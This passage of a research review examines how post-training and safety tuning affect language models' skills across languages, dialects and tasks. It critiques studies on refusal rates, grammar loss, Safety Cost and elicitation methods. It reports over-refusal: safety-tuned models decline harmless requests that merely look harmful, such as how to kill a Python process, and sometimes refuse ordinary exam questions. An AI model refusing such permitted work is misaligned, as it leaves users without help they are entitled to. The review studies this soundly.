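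A failure of invariance can itself be useful evidence for someone looking for hidden losses. A leaderboard needs invariance because it compares models on one scale, but a developer who has just tuned a model wants to know whether that scale still describes it. If chemistry items became harder after tuning while the others did not, chemistry is the skill to investigate. Both explanations that Sühr and colleagues offer remain possible, just as a DIF flag may reflect either a faulty item or a second skill.

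This reply works only if some items keep the same difficulty after tuning. If every item's difficulty changed by a different amount, there would be no stable items to set the scale, and the developer could report that the benchmark behaves differently but not which skills declined.

### Refusals in ten languages

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, used a statistical model with built-in partial invariance to analyze a large set of safety tests. They gave 315 harmful requests in each of ten languages to 16 language models from five developers. They ran most of the models at four randomness settings, which gave 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every request ten times, producing about 1.9 million responses in all, and another language model judged whether each response was safe. The study therefore measured refusal of harmful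 requests, not capability.

The chance that configuration j responds safely to request i in language L is

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−α<sub>i</sub>[(θ<sub>j</sub> + δ<sub>jL</sub>) − (β<sub>i</sub> + γ<sub>L</sub> + τ<sub>iL</sub>)]</sup>)

- θ<sub>j</sub> is the configuration's general tendency to respond safely.
- δ<sub>jL</sub> is how much safer or less safe that configuration is in language L.
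- β<sub>i</sub> is how hard the request is to handle safely in English.
- γ<sub>L</sub> is the extra difficulty that language L adds to all requests.
- τ<sub>iL</sub> is the extra difficulty of this particular request in language L, which is its DIF.
- α<sub>i</sub> is the request's discrimination.

English is the reference language, so δ, γ and τ are zero there. For a configuration with θ = 1 and a request with β = 0 and α = 1, the chance of a safe response in English is 73 percent. If δ is −0.2 and γ is 0.3 in Swahili, the chance falls to 62 percent there, and a τ of 0.5 lowers it further, to 50 percent.

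The data alone cannot separate γ from τ, because adding 0.5 to the difficulty of Swahili and subtracting 0.5 from every request's Swahili shift gives the same predictions. To separate them, Zhang and colleagues chose 40 anchor requests that seemed to behave most similarly across languages and assumed that their shifts were very close to zero. For the other 275, they used a horseshoe prior, a starting assumption that pulls most shifts towards zero but lets a few be large if the data support them. The usual purification procedure had left no anchors, because a request that was stable in one language often shifted in another.

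To check the choice of anchors, they simulated data in which they knew which requests had DIF. They planted shifts of 0.46 logits, ran the selection, and counted how many of the 40 chosen anchors had a planted shift. In a third version, they drew shifts of various sizes from their own estimates, and 59 percent of these shifts made requests harder. Each figure is an average over 300 simulations.

| Requests with planted DIF (%) | Bad anchors, shifts balanced (%) | Bad anchors, all shifts harder (%) | Bad anchors, shifts as estimated (%) |
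|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 25 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| 40 | 2.4 | 33.8 | 17.3 |
| 50 | 4.2 | 60.4 | 27.0 |

Random choice would produce about as many bad anchors as the first column shows. The method does very well when the shifts go both ways, but worse than random choice when half the requests shift and all of those become harder. Tuning that damages performance on many items would produce such one-way shifts. The last column is partly circular, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, because the analysis that produced its shifts used the anchors under test.

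The formula also assumes metric invariance, since α has no subscript for language. Zhang and colleagues' own checks cast doubt on this assumption. In a logistic regression test, the anchors showed non-uniform DIF, a sign of unequal discrimination, in an average of 3.0 of the nine other languages, and the other candidates showed it in an average of 5.6. Some of the estimated shifts in difficulty may therefore reflect differences in discrimination.

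Twenty-two of the 61 configurations were least safe in English, although earlier work had led the researchers to expect more failures in languages with little training data. The 22 include all 16 configurations of Grok, which gave unsafe responses 22.0 percent of the time in English and 12.3 percent in Bengali. Configurations of the same model are not independent evidence, but 6 of the 16 underlying models were also least safe in English, as were 22 of 53 configurations on a second benchmark. Misunderstanding of the requests does not seem to explain the pattern, since only 2.2 percent of Grok's responses showed incomprehension.

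The shifts in single requests were most common in Javanese and Swahili. In those languages, 44 and 34 percent of the non-anchor requests were harder than in English by more than the language's overall effect, compared with 17 to 27 percent in the other seven. Some of the largest shifts came from faulty translations, such as one that turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car", but translation quality explained only about 1 percent of the variation overall. Native speakers examined 30 perfectly translated requests with extreme shifts and found that 12 involved ideas that were foreign to the culture or sounded less threatening in it.

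Including τ improved the predictions. Given a randomly chosen pair of held-out responses, one safe and one unsafe, the full model gave the safe one a higher probability 94 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent without τ. This is good evidence that many of the shifts are real. But which requests look most shifted depends on the reference. When the researchers used other languages instead of English as the reference, the lists of the 100 largest shifts shared only about 55 entries on average.

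A developer could use the same formula for tuning by letting L stand for the model's version, untuned or tuned. Then γ would be the general effect of tuning and τ the extra effect on each item. The developer would need answers to capability items, because in Zhang and colleagues' data a model that refuses everything gets the best possible score. The analysis would also need many matched pairs.

### Translated mathematics and knowledge tests

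*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) tested the capability of about 100 instruction-tuned models with fewer than 20 billion parameters on two translated benchmarks: MGSM, with 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and 400 questions from Global MMLU in seven languages. Unlike a matched pair, which compares two models on the same test, this design keeps the models fixed and changes the language of the test.

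Rankings of MGSM items by difficulty agreed moderately across languages, scoring 0.54 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Rankings by discrimination scored only 0.19. Noise does not seem to be the main reason for the low score, because discrimination estimates from two halves of the model pool had an average correlation of 0.61 within a language, compared with 0.10 between languages. Metric invariance therefore appears to fail between translations of the same test.

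To test for DIF, Dhar and colleagues used the quarter of items with the most stable difficulty rankings as anchors and compared the rest with their English versions. They limited the expected share of false discoveries to 5 percent.

| Benchmark | Tested items with significant DIF, average (%) | Range across languages (%) | Average size of shift (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | 48.3 | 34–63 | 1.14 |
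| Global MMLU | 31.8 | 21–69 | 1.50 |

On MMLU, Swahili had the highest rate and Spanish had the lowest. On MGSM, Swahili and Telugu tied for the highest. The percentages leave out the anchors, which the researchers picked for their stability. If none of the anchors had DIF, the rate for all 250 MGSM items would be about 36 percent. The average shifts are probably somewhat too large as well, because random error in either direction adds to an estimate's absolute size.

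The results by subject are harder to interpret. Dhar and colleagues conclude that science questions are more stable across languages, because their difficulty rankings agree more closely. But science, technology and mathematics questions also had the highest rate of DIF, 45.1 percent, compared with 23.5 percent in the humanities. Both findings can be true, because questions with widely spaced difficulties can each shift by a logit and keep their order. The size of the shifts matters more than the order for a developer comparing scores between languages.

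This DIF means that much of the gap between a tuned model's results on Swahili items and on their English versions may come from the translations, so only a gap wider than the untuned model's is evidence of a loss. The study did not compare the models with their untuned versions, so the DIF does not measure the effect of tuning.

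## Do some languages and groups of users lose more than others?

To find out whether post-training widens the gaps between languages, researchers have to test the same model in each language before and after post-training. In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability in Large Language Models*, Chen and Jumelet (2026) did this for grammar in 101 languages.

### Grammar before and after post-training

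Their benchmark, MultiBLiMP, has 121,305 pairs of sentences that differ in one word form, and only one sentence in each pair is grammatical. In one English pair, the ungrammatical sentence begins "Many details remains to be worked out". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50 percent. The table shows the average over all languages for the largest model tested in each of six families.

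| Model | Before post-training (%) | After (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 85.56 | 76.09 | −9.5 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 84.17 | 79.46 | −4.7 |
| Qwen 3 (30B) | 80.37 | 78.14 | −2.2 |
| TinyAya (3.35B) | 76.68 | 74.61 | −2.1 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 80.88 | 79.19 | −1.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 (35B) | 83.45 | 82.44 | −1.0 |
| Average | 81.85 | 78.32 | −3.5 |

Chen and Jumelet also compared the two versions of each model item by item. Gemma 4 lost 14.5 percent of the items and gained 2.9 percent. The net loss of 11.6 points is larger than the 9.5 in the table because it weights all items equally, while the table weights all languages equally. All six families lost more items than they gained, and the ratio of losses to gains ranged from 1.4 in Qwen 3.5 to 5.0 in Gemma 4. Because gains offset so few of Gemma 4's losses, the average on this benchmark reveals the decline, but a developer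 who tests only knowledge and reasoning would still miss it.

Loss rates were higher on rarer word forms. Gemma 4's loss rate was 37.4 percent on the dual (a form for exactly two things), 21.5 percent on the plural, and 11.7 percent on the third person.

The comparison changes the format as well as the model. Chen and Jumelet scored base models on plain sentences, but for post-trained models they put the sentences inside a chat template, the markup that separates a user's messages from the model's replies. Even adding one introductory sentence in English that named the language raised the score of the base version of Qwen 3 8B from 72.2 to 81.8 percent, a bigger change than post-training made in any row of the table. Scoring the post-trained models on plain sentences as well would separate the effects of format and post-training. The developers also have not disclosed their post-training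 recipes, so nobody can tell how much of the loss comes from safety tuning.

### Which languages lost the most?

Chen and Jumelet sorted the languages into four tiers by how much text each has in Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. They conclude that the languages with the least text lose the most. The results for Gemma 4 show that whether this is right depends on the unit of measurement. The last two columns are calculated from the tier averages.

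| Web text in the language | Languages | Before (%) | After (%) | Loss (points) | Share of above-chance accuracy lost (%) | Change in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very much (such as English) | 7 | 98.9 | 91.8 | 7.1 | 14 | −2.0 |
| Much (such as Turkish) | 38 | 97.8 | 87.0 | 10.8 | 23 | −1.9 |
| Some (such as Welsh) | 20 | 88.2 | 77.0 | 11.3 | 29 | −0.8 |
| Little or none (such as Gothic) | 36 | 68.6 | 61.1 | 7.5 | 40 | −0.3 |

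In percentage points, the two middle tiers lost the most. In log odds, the unit of the item response models, English and its peers lost the most, because their error rate rose about sevenfold, from 1.1 to 8.2 percent. The lowest tier comes out worst only on the measure that Chen and Jumelet chose, the loss as a share of what the model knew beyond chance:

Normalised tax = (a<sub>pre</sub> − a<sub>post</sub>) / (a<sub>pre</sub> − 0.5)

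This is a reasonable way to measure how much of a skill survived, since a model that scores 60 percent can lose only 10 points before it is guessing. Based on the tier averages, the lowest tier lost the largest share in five of the six families, all except TinyAya, although only barely in Qwen 3.5.

However, the share becomes erratic when scores are near 50 percent. TinyAya's score in Sanskrit rose from 56.8 to 58.3 percent, which counts as a 22 percent gain because the share is calculated from the points above 50. In an average over languages, that gain cancels two losses the size of TinyAya's loss in Russian (4.4 points, or 9 percent). As a result, TinyAya has the lowest average tax of the six families, at 1.4 percent, even though it lost more points than Llama 3 or Qwen 3.5. For Gemma 3, the lowest tier's tax was 20.6 percent, but its 95 percent interval of 12.8 to 28.1 overlaps the interval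 for the tier above.

The contrast looks larger in single items, where the loss rate rose from 8.0 percent in the top tier to 25.4 percent in the lowest. Chen and Jumelet do not state which model these figures describe, but the results around them are for Gemma 4. The rates appear to be shares of the items that the base model got right, so they count a lucky guess that later went wrong as a loss. This inflates the rate far more in the lowest tier, where Gemma 4's base version got about 31 percent of the items wrong. If it guessed between two options whenever it did not know the answer, it got about another 31 percent right by luck. If the post-trained model guessed again on those items, it would get half of them wrong, which is 23 percent of the base version's right answers. The same calculation gives less than 1 percent in the top tier. The real effect of luck is probably smaller, since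 a post-trained model is likely to repeat many of its base model's guesses. Still, luck could account for much of the 25.4 percent and almost none of the 8.0 percent.

### Matching items on how firmly the model held them

Chen and Jumelet tried to make the tiers comparable by taking into account how firmly the base model held each answer. They measured this by the margin:

Margin = ln P(grammatical sentence) − ln P(ungrammatical sentence)

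Post-training mostly removed answers that the base model held weakly. In Gemma 4, the median margin was 5.0 for lost items and 8.0 for retained ones. A logistic regression used each item's margin, tier and three features of its grammar to predict whether it would be lost. At the same margin, the odds of losing an item were 2.3 to 4.3 times as high in the lowest tier as in the top tier, depending on the family. If a top-tier item had an 8 percent chance of being lost, a comparable item in the lowest tier would have a 17 to 27 percent chance.

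Like a DIF test, this regression compares two groups only after matching them, but it matches on the margin instead of ability. Its groups also consist of items instead of test takers, and each regression has only one test taker. The regression counts only losses, whereas with the skill-group interaction δ, gains in a language could offset its losses.

Matching items on their margins probably leaves some luck in the comparison. In the base version of Gemma 3, a tenth of the items in the lowest tier had margins of −5 or below, meaning the model strongly preferred the wrong sentence. If chance favours the right sentence as often as the wrong one, another tenth had margins of +5 or above by luck. These would make up 20 to 40 percent of the tier's items with margins that high. In the top tier, nine tenths of the margins were 3.5 or higher, so confident errors were rare, and lucky confident answers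 presumably were too. An item from the lowest tier is therefore more likely to be lucky than a top-tier item with the same margin, and so easier to lose. A second measurement of the base model would help, as it does whenever items are chosen for being correct. Chen and Jumelet already have one in the base models' results with an introductory sentence.

The lowest tier is also a poor guide to how post-training affects the people who use these models, because 52 percent of its items are in Old Church Slavonic, Classical Armenian and Gothic. There is good evidence, after allowing for the difference in format, that post-training weakened the models' grammar in many languages, but much weaker evidence that speakers of small living languages lost more than English speakers.

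### Damage to single constructions

An average for one language can hide a loss, just as an average over many can. *UrBLiMP* (Adeeba, Dillon and colleagues, 2025) tested ten features of Urdu grammar with 5,696 sentence pairs. One is the experiencer subject, as in "I liked this post", where Urdu uses a form that means "to me" instead of "I". Another is the honorific, which needs a plural verb to show respect for one person. The table gives accuracy before and after instruction tuning for the four sizes of Gemma 3.

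| Model | Average of ten features (%) | Experiencer subjects (%) | Honorifics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 86.7 → 71.5 | 79.0 → 62.7 | 73.2 → 55.6 |
| 4B | 88.1 → 78.9 | 84.2 → 56.5 | 73.9 → 74.5 |
| 12B | 92.7 → 85.9 | 94.1 → 76.1 | 85.0 → 79.7 |
| 27B | 92.4 → 86.8 | 84.2 → 56.1 | 84.3 → 85.0 |

The largest model's average fell by 5.6 points, and half of that drop came from experiencer subjects, where its accuracy ended up little better than guessing. Accuracy on this construction fell by at least 16 points at every model size, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Adeeba and colleagues scored the sentences directly and mention no chat template, so a change of format is probably not the cause. Instruction tuning does not always have this effect. In IBM's Granite family, accuracy on experiencer subjects fell from 91.1 to 60.7 percent in the 8B model but rose from 77.0 to 92.1 percent in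 the 2B model.

*QFrBLiMP* (2025) gives a similar example from Québec French. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 96.5 to 85.1 percent on standard negation after instruction tuning. The paper presents the base and instruction-tuned versions of this model as the best example of such damage, so this drop probably overstates the typical loss.

One likely reason some languages lose more is that post-training data is mostly English. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) compared four chat models with their base models on finding answers in a passage, in nine languages. All four got worse in Bengali, by 0.8 to 12.7 percent, although two of them improved in most languages. About 13 percent of the fine-tuning data for one of those two, Tülu 2, was not in English, but only 71 of its roughly 1.3 million examples were in Bengali. Another model, Zephyr, whose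 data was 99.9 percent English, got significantly worse in six of the nine languages. On a multiple-choice reading test, no model got significantly worse in any language, so the models may have become worse at extracting an answer rather than at understanding the text.

*English is Not All You Need* (Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation with 220 controlled fine-tuning runs on mathematics and on calls to software tools. Training on English data alone was usually not the best choice, even for English, and adding more languages most helped the languages with little text. Because the runs only compare training recipes, they show how developers could reduce uneven results but don't measure how much any model has lost.

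### Refusal training in twelve languages

These comparisons all cover post-training in general, but Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) isolated refusal training in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. They started from two Llama 3.1 models that no longer refused harmful requests and used preference training to teach them to refuse again. They trained one version on examples in twelve European languages and another on English examples only.

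Scores on Global MMLU, the translated knowledge exam, fell only slightly after training, and by about the same amount in every language. With all twelve languages in the training data, the smaller model (8 billion parameters) averaged 52.04 percent, down from 52.35. The average fell 0.28 points in the study's high-resource languages and 0.35 points in the low-resource languages it tested (Polish, Czech and Lithuanian).

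The models' writing gave a different result. Krasnodębska and colleagues asked the models to rephrase sentences, give opinions and write polite requests, and had another language model grade the answers for fluency and correctness. In the smaller model, both grades fell more in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. In the larger one, fluency usually improved but correctness declined, again most in low-resource languages. A multiple-choice exam cannot detect this kind of damage, but the evidence of lost skill is weak because it rests on 50 prompts per language and one model's grades.

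English-only training also made the smaller model much more likely to answer in the wrong language. The share of replies in the language of the request dropped by nearly 40 percent for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. The requests seem to have been the study's harmful ones, so many of the wrong-language replies may have been refusals in English. Such refusals would matter to users, but they wouldn't show that the model had become worse at these languages.

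### Safety Cost

Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, measured helpfulness instead of skill. They compared four safety-tuned models with versions of the same models whose refusal behaviour had been removed. Both versions answered harmless requests that look harmful, such as how to kill a Python process, meaning a running program. GPT-5-mini then judged which answer was more helpful. The Safety Cost in language L is the rate at which it preferred the version without refusals:

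Cost<sub>L</sub> = P(M<sub>unaligned</sub> ≻ M<sub>aligned</sub> | L)

If the two versions were equally helpful, the loss figure would be about 50 percent. The figures are averages over three benchmarks, with 100 prompts from each, translated from English into five other languages.

| Safety Cost (%) | English | Chinese | Vietnamese | Arabic | Korean | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.5 | 33.6 | 37.6 | 36.9 | 37.6 | 38.6 |
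| Qwen2.5 72B | 28.4 | 34.0 | 40.0 | 41.4 | 40.6 | 40.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.1 | 44.1 | 51.9 | 54.7 | 53.9 | 48.9 |
| Qwen3 32B, without reasoning | 57.4 | 55.6 | 47.0 | 44.1 | 43.8 | 45.0 |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that people who write in other languages consistently lose more than English users. Their results show this only for Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5, where the average loss in other languages was 19.3 and 10.9 points higher than in English. The difference was 0.6 points for Llama, well within the noise for 300 prompts per language, and for Qwen3 the average loss was 10.3 points lower than in English. Even for Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5, every measured loss was below 50 percent, so the judge usually preferred the safety-tuned answer, though its advantage was smaller outside English.

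The researchers attribute Qwen3's small capability losses to safety training that fails to take effect outside English, but their own safety results give this little support. Safety training cut Qwen3's rate of unsafe answers to a set of harmful requests by 72 points in English and by 65 to 72 points in the other five languages.

Refusals explain only part of the gaps. Refusal rates and losses followed nearly the same pattern on only one of the three benchmarks, the one with the most borderline prompts. In Qwen2.5, safety tuning raised refusals on ordinary OR-Bench prompts by one point in both English and Korean, yet the loss was 9.2 points larger in Korean. Across all three benchmarks, tuning raised refusal rates about 9 points more in the other languages than in English for Gemma 3, and about 5 points more for Qwen2.5. Each extra refusal per hundred prompts can add at most one point to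 the loss, so refusals account for no more than about half of the gap in either model. When both versions of a model answered, the judge's reasons mostly concerned how practical and complete the answers were.

Removing refusals might have damaged the comparison models more in some languages than in others. To check, Yoon and colleagues ran both versions of each model on ordinary multilingual tests. In Gemma 3, removing refusals lowered scores by 2.5 points in English and by 3.0 to 4.8 in the other five languages, which would make the loss outside English look smaller than it was. In Qwen2.5, scores fell by 2.5 points in English and 0.3 to 1.4 elsewhere, a small bias that would make the loss outside English look larger. They also repeated the judging with 300 harmless requests that do not look harmful. The gap to English shrank from 19.3 to 6.2 points in Gemma 3 and disappeared in Qwen2.5.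 This is good evidence that most of the gap in these two models is specific to requests near the boundary of what they refuse.

Longer answers may also have swayed the judge. Among pairs of similar length, the gap fell to 13.3 points in Gemma 3 and 8.0 in Qwen2.5. The choice of judge seems to matter less, since native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese agreed with GPT-5-mini on about 77 percent of verdicts.

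Finally, they trained two models from the same base, Qwen3-8B, so that neither needed its refusals removed. Both learned from 60,000 multilingual instructions. One then got 20,000 more of the same kind, and the other got 20,000 English safety examples.

| | English | Chinese | Vietnamese | Arabic | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Cost (%) | 57.9 | 41.5 | 43.8 | 41.4 | 39.5 |

Helpfulness fell most in English, the reverse of the main finding. The safety-trained model also saw fewer examples in other languages than the model it was compared with, but that should have increased its losses in those languages, so it cannot explain the result. Yoon and colleagues note that the released Qwen3 shows the same order of languages, and they take the agreement as support for their method of removing refusals. It is some support, but the experiment does not reproduce the higher losses in Gemma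 3 and Qwen2.5. It does show that safety data in one language can reduce helpfulness mainly in that language.

### Dialects, countries and other user groups

Ryan and colleagues also compared three varieties of English. The models read transcripts of a word-guessing game between speakers from the United States, India or Nigeria and had to name the secret word. Base models were right about 5 to 8 percent of the time in every variety. One round of fine-tuning raised Mistral 7B's accuracy by 29.3 points for American English, 20.3 for Nigerian and 15.2 for Indian. Across the models, the gap between varieties grew from about 1 point to as much as 17.1 points.

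Every group was better off than before, so this is an uneven gain. The inequality may not be new, either. The base models scored so close to zero that they may not have followed the game, and a difference in how well they understood the three varieties would hardly have shown.

In the results for countries, the models' answers to opinion surveys moved closer after alignment to those of Americans, relative to those of people in Jordan, China and Nigeria. A Nigerian user might reasonably object to that, but it isn't evidence that the models became worse at any task.

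Later work on African American English has mostly measured preferences and bias:

- *Aligning to What?* (2025) found that the biases a model acquired in pre-training largely persisted through preference training, even when the training data was in African American English.
- *DiaLLM* (2026) cites *Rejected Dialects* (2025) for the finding that reward models, which score answers during preference training, steer models towards mainstream white English.
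- *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) comes closer to measuring skill. It compared the sentiment that six finished models assigned to posts in African American English and to the same posts in standard English. The label depended on the dialect for 13 to 48 percent of posts, after the exclusion of posts whose label also changed between two African American versions. Without the models' untuned versions, this cannot show whether alignment caused the difference.

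Yoon and colleagues cite other studies in which refusals varied with the persona or demographic group in the prompt. These findings also concern willingness to answer.

A developer could test whether tuning reduced accuracy more for one group of users than another by asking the model the same questions in two wordings, such as standard English and a dialect, before and after tuning. Subtracting the change on each standard question from the change on its dialect version removes both the model's earlier weakness in the dialect and any general effect of tuning. With 1,000 questions, and 10 percent of the answers changing in each wording, the smallest detectable difference is about 4 percentage points.

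## Is the skill gone, refused, or only harder to draw out?

A model that starts failing chemistry questions after tuning may have lost some of its ability in chemistry. It may also be failing because it refuses the questions, writes answers that the scoring software cannot read, or needs a different prompt than before. To find out which, a developer has to read the responses, ask again in other ways, or train the model a little further.

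### Why right-or-wrong marks cannot show the cause

In the invented benchmark, the model fell from 70 to 50 correct answers on the 100 items in one skill group. Here are four ways that could happen.

| Version of the model | Refused | Unreadable | Readable but wrong | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| Tuned, skill damaged | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Tuned, prompt no longer draws the skill out | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
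| Tuned, refuses some questions | 29 | 0 | 21 | 50 |
| Tuned, writes answers in a new format | 0 | 29 | 21 | 50 |

If the four tuned models miss the same 50 items, their rows in the response matrix are identical. Item response models, DIF tests and invariance tests use only those rows, so they give the same result for all four, however many items the benchmark has. Which items the models miss can hint at the cause. For example, failures that cluster on questions about poisons suggest refusals, but a real loss of toxicology knowledge would produce the same pattern.

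Evaluators can identify refusals and unreadable answers by recording each separately. A damaged skill and an unsuitable prompt still look the same in the results, so telling them apart requires new tests.

### Counting refusals and unreadable answers separately

Some benchmarks define refusal too broadly to show whether a model lacks a skill or is refusing to use it. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) counts every response without a readable choice from A to D as a refusal, grouping policy refusals with admissions of uncertainty and badly formatted answers. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) has a separate category for partial refusals, in which the model complies but adds a disclaimer or ethical warning.

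*When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) labels each response as an attempted answer or one of three kinds of refusal, and separately marks responses that contain both. It then compares response policies by counting how many items move from an attempted answer to each kind of refusal, and how many move back. The same counts would work for a matched pair of models before and after tuning.

Refusals are not limited to safety tests. *My Answer is C* (2024) reports some even on MMLU.

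A rise in refusals does not show that the model could have answered the questions it refused. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests this in two passes. In the first, the model can answer or decline. In the second, a new system prompt requires it to answer every question it declined. Suppose the model in the table refuses 29 questions and then answers 20 of them correctly. Its total is 70 again, so the skill is intact. If it answers only five correctly, the refusals were hiding a real loss of skill.

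The second pass can overstate or understate how much skill remains. On multiple-choice items, some forced answers will be correct by chance, which inflates the score. The score can also be too low, because Pan and colleagues designed the test for factual questions that a model declines when it lacks the knowledge to answer. A model trained to refuse for safety reasons may keep refusing, or give a vague answer that the scorer marks wrong.

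Dropping the refused items and calculating accuracy on the rest is a poor way to tell whether a model has lost a skill. Pan and colleagues used system prompts to make five models more or less willing to answer, without changing their weights. In every model, more cautious prompts lowered the share of all questions answered correctly but raised accuracy on the questions attempted, because the models tended to skip questions they would have got wrong. A tuned model that has become more cautious could therefore seem to have lost skill on the first measure and gained it on the second.

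When grading software may have failed to read a model's answers, the simplest test is to grade the same responses again with different software. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, compared two graders on MATH-500. With the standard grader, the base version of Qwen3-14B scored 88.8 percent and the instruction-tuned version 78.0. With Math-Verify, they scored 85.2 and 84.4, so the gap shrank from 10.8 points to 0.8. Most of the apparent loss seems to come from how the tuned model wrote its answers. But Math-Verify also lowered the base model's score by 3.6 points, and someone would have to read the disputed answers to tell which grader is right.

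### Giving examples or rewording the prompt

If a different prompt restores the score, the skill was still there. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) made this point about fine-tuning in a paper on "implicit inference", a model's unstated inference about which task it faces. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites their paper for the finding that a different prompt can restore lost capabilities.

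Munjal and colleagues provide a large example. They tested base and instruction-tuned models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, first without worked examples and then with eight. A problem counted as solved if at least one of 20 attempts was right. The tuned models' scores without worked examples are the base scores minus the reported gaps.

| Model | Worked examples | Base (%) | Instruction-tuned (%) | Gap (points) |
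|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | None | 90.8 | 58.2 | 32.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | Eight | 95.4 | 91.5 | 3.9 |
| Kimi K2 | None | 98.9 | 67.7 | 31.2 |
| Kimi K2 | Eight | 97.9 | 95.8 | 2.1 |

When Llama is tested without examples, instruction tuning appears to remove a third of its school mathematics ability. Most of that loss disappears when the model gets eight examples. Munjal and colleagues conclude that tuned models match or exceed base models only when they get examples, but the two tuned models here still trail their base models slightly, even with examples.

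The size of the gap without examples is uncertain because the two versions generated their attempts differently. The base models started each attempt with a different first token (a word or part of a word), while the tuned models used ordinary random sampling, which may produce less varied attempts. This does not undermine the main result, since the tuned Llama's own score rose by 33 points when it got examples.

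Success with any fair prompt is good evidence that a model has a skill, but failure with several prompts is only weak evidence that it lacks the skill. Success with worked examples is harder to interpret, because the examples show the expected format, identify the task and may also teach the model something. To check whether format alone was the problem, a developer can use examples from an unrelated task with the same answer format. If the score recovers, the model did not need examples of the original task.

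The comparison should let both versions benefit equally from a better prompt. Adding examples to the prompt does not always help. The base version of Qwen3-8B fell from 97.7 to 93.0 percent on GSM8K with examples. It is reasonable to try several prompts on each version and compare the best results. The developer should choose the prompts using one half of the items and score the models on the other half, because the best of several noisy scores is usually too high.

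Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, give a reason to include worked examples in the base model's prompts. They instruction-tuned 90 models and found that performance across tasks correlated significantly with that of the base models given examples. This suggests that instruction tuning largely changes how to draw out abilities a model already has. The correlation does not rule out a hidden loss, because it can stay high across many tasks when one skill collapses.

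### Four ways of asking about grammar

The 101-language study found that post-training weakened grammar in all six model families. It also shows how much of such a loss prompts can explain. Chen and Jumelet scored the models in four ways. Three use sentence probabilities, with no introductory sentence, one in English, or one in the language being tested. The fourth asks the model which sentence is correct. The table averages scores for the largest model from each family.

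| Method | Base (%) | Post-trained (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities, no introduction | 81.9 | 78.3 | 3.5 |
| Probabilities, introduction in English | 83.6 | 80.1 | 3.4 |
| Probabilities, introduction in the language itself | 84.0 | 80.6 | 3.4 |
| Direct question | 70.1 | 69.6 | 0.5 |

Chen and Jumelet conclude that prompting in a language with little text recovers hidden competence in it. Their measure of the gain covers only post-trained models, so it isn't evidence that post-training hid that competence. The introduction raised base models' scores by 2.1 points on average and post-trained models' by 2.3, so almost the whole gap between them remained.

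The small gap on the direct question is misleading too. Llama 3 and TinyAya scored between 54 and 58 percent on it both before and after post-training, and random guessing would score 50 percent, so their scores had little room to fall.

Gemma 4 is an exception. It had the largest drop of the six families without an introduction, but its score on the direct question fell only from 84.4 to 82.3 percent. The post-trained model therefore has more grammatical ability than its sentence probabilities suggest. Using the best method for each version reduces Gemma 4's loss from 9.5 to 6.0 points and the average loss across all six families from 3.5 to 2.7 points. Better elicitation thus explains about a quarter of the average measured loss, mostly because of Gemma 4.

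### Reading probabilities and sampling many answers

A developer can also check whether the model gives the right option the highest probability, whatever it writes. If it does but then writes something else, the knowledge is probably intact. Post-trained Llama 3 chose the right sentence 79.2 percent of the time by probability and 57.3 percent when asked. But the gap was even wider in the base version, at 80.9 and 54.5 percent, so post-training did not cause it. A developer can therefore learn about the effect of tuning only by measuring the gap in both versions.

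The usual shortcut for scoring multiple-choice exams is to read the probabilities of the option letters at the start of the response. *My Answer is C* shows that in instruction-tuned models, the most likely letter often differs from the written answer. A model may be most likely to begin with "I", as in "I can't help with that". Ranking the letters then shows which option it favours, but not whether it would ever give that answer. Probabilities can also underestimate a tuned model's knowledge, as Gemma 4 shows.

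Repeated sampling tests whether a right answer is still within reach. If the chance of a right answer in one attempt is p, the chance of at least one in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

A model that fails once but succeeds within 20 attempts has kept some of the skill. But this measure can change little even when the skill declines a lot. If tuning lowers the chance of success on one attempt from 70 to 10 percent, the chance of success within 20 attempts falls only from almost 100 to 88 percent. Like the Ever Correct Score, the measure is also of little use on four-option questions, because a model that guesses will probably be right at least once in many attempts.

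A model that fails every attempt at a problem may still have the skill to solve it. Without examples, the tuned Llama 3 70B failed all 20 attempts on about 42 percent of the GSM8K problems, but it solved most of those problems when given examples.

### Brief retraining

If no prompt works, the developer can train the tuned model briefly on the lost skill and see how quickly it returns. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, used invented facts to make sure that such training could not simply teach the answers again:

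1. They trained a small model on the biographies of 100,000 fictional people, with facts such as birthdays and employers.
2. They taught it to answer questions about those people, until its accuracy was close to 100 percent.
3. They trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions fell to about 10 percent.
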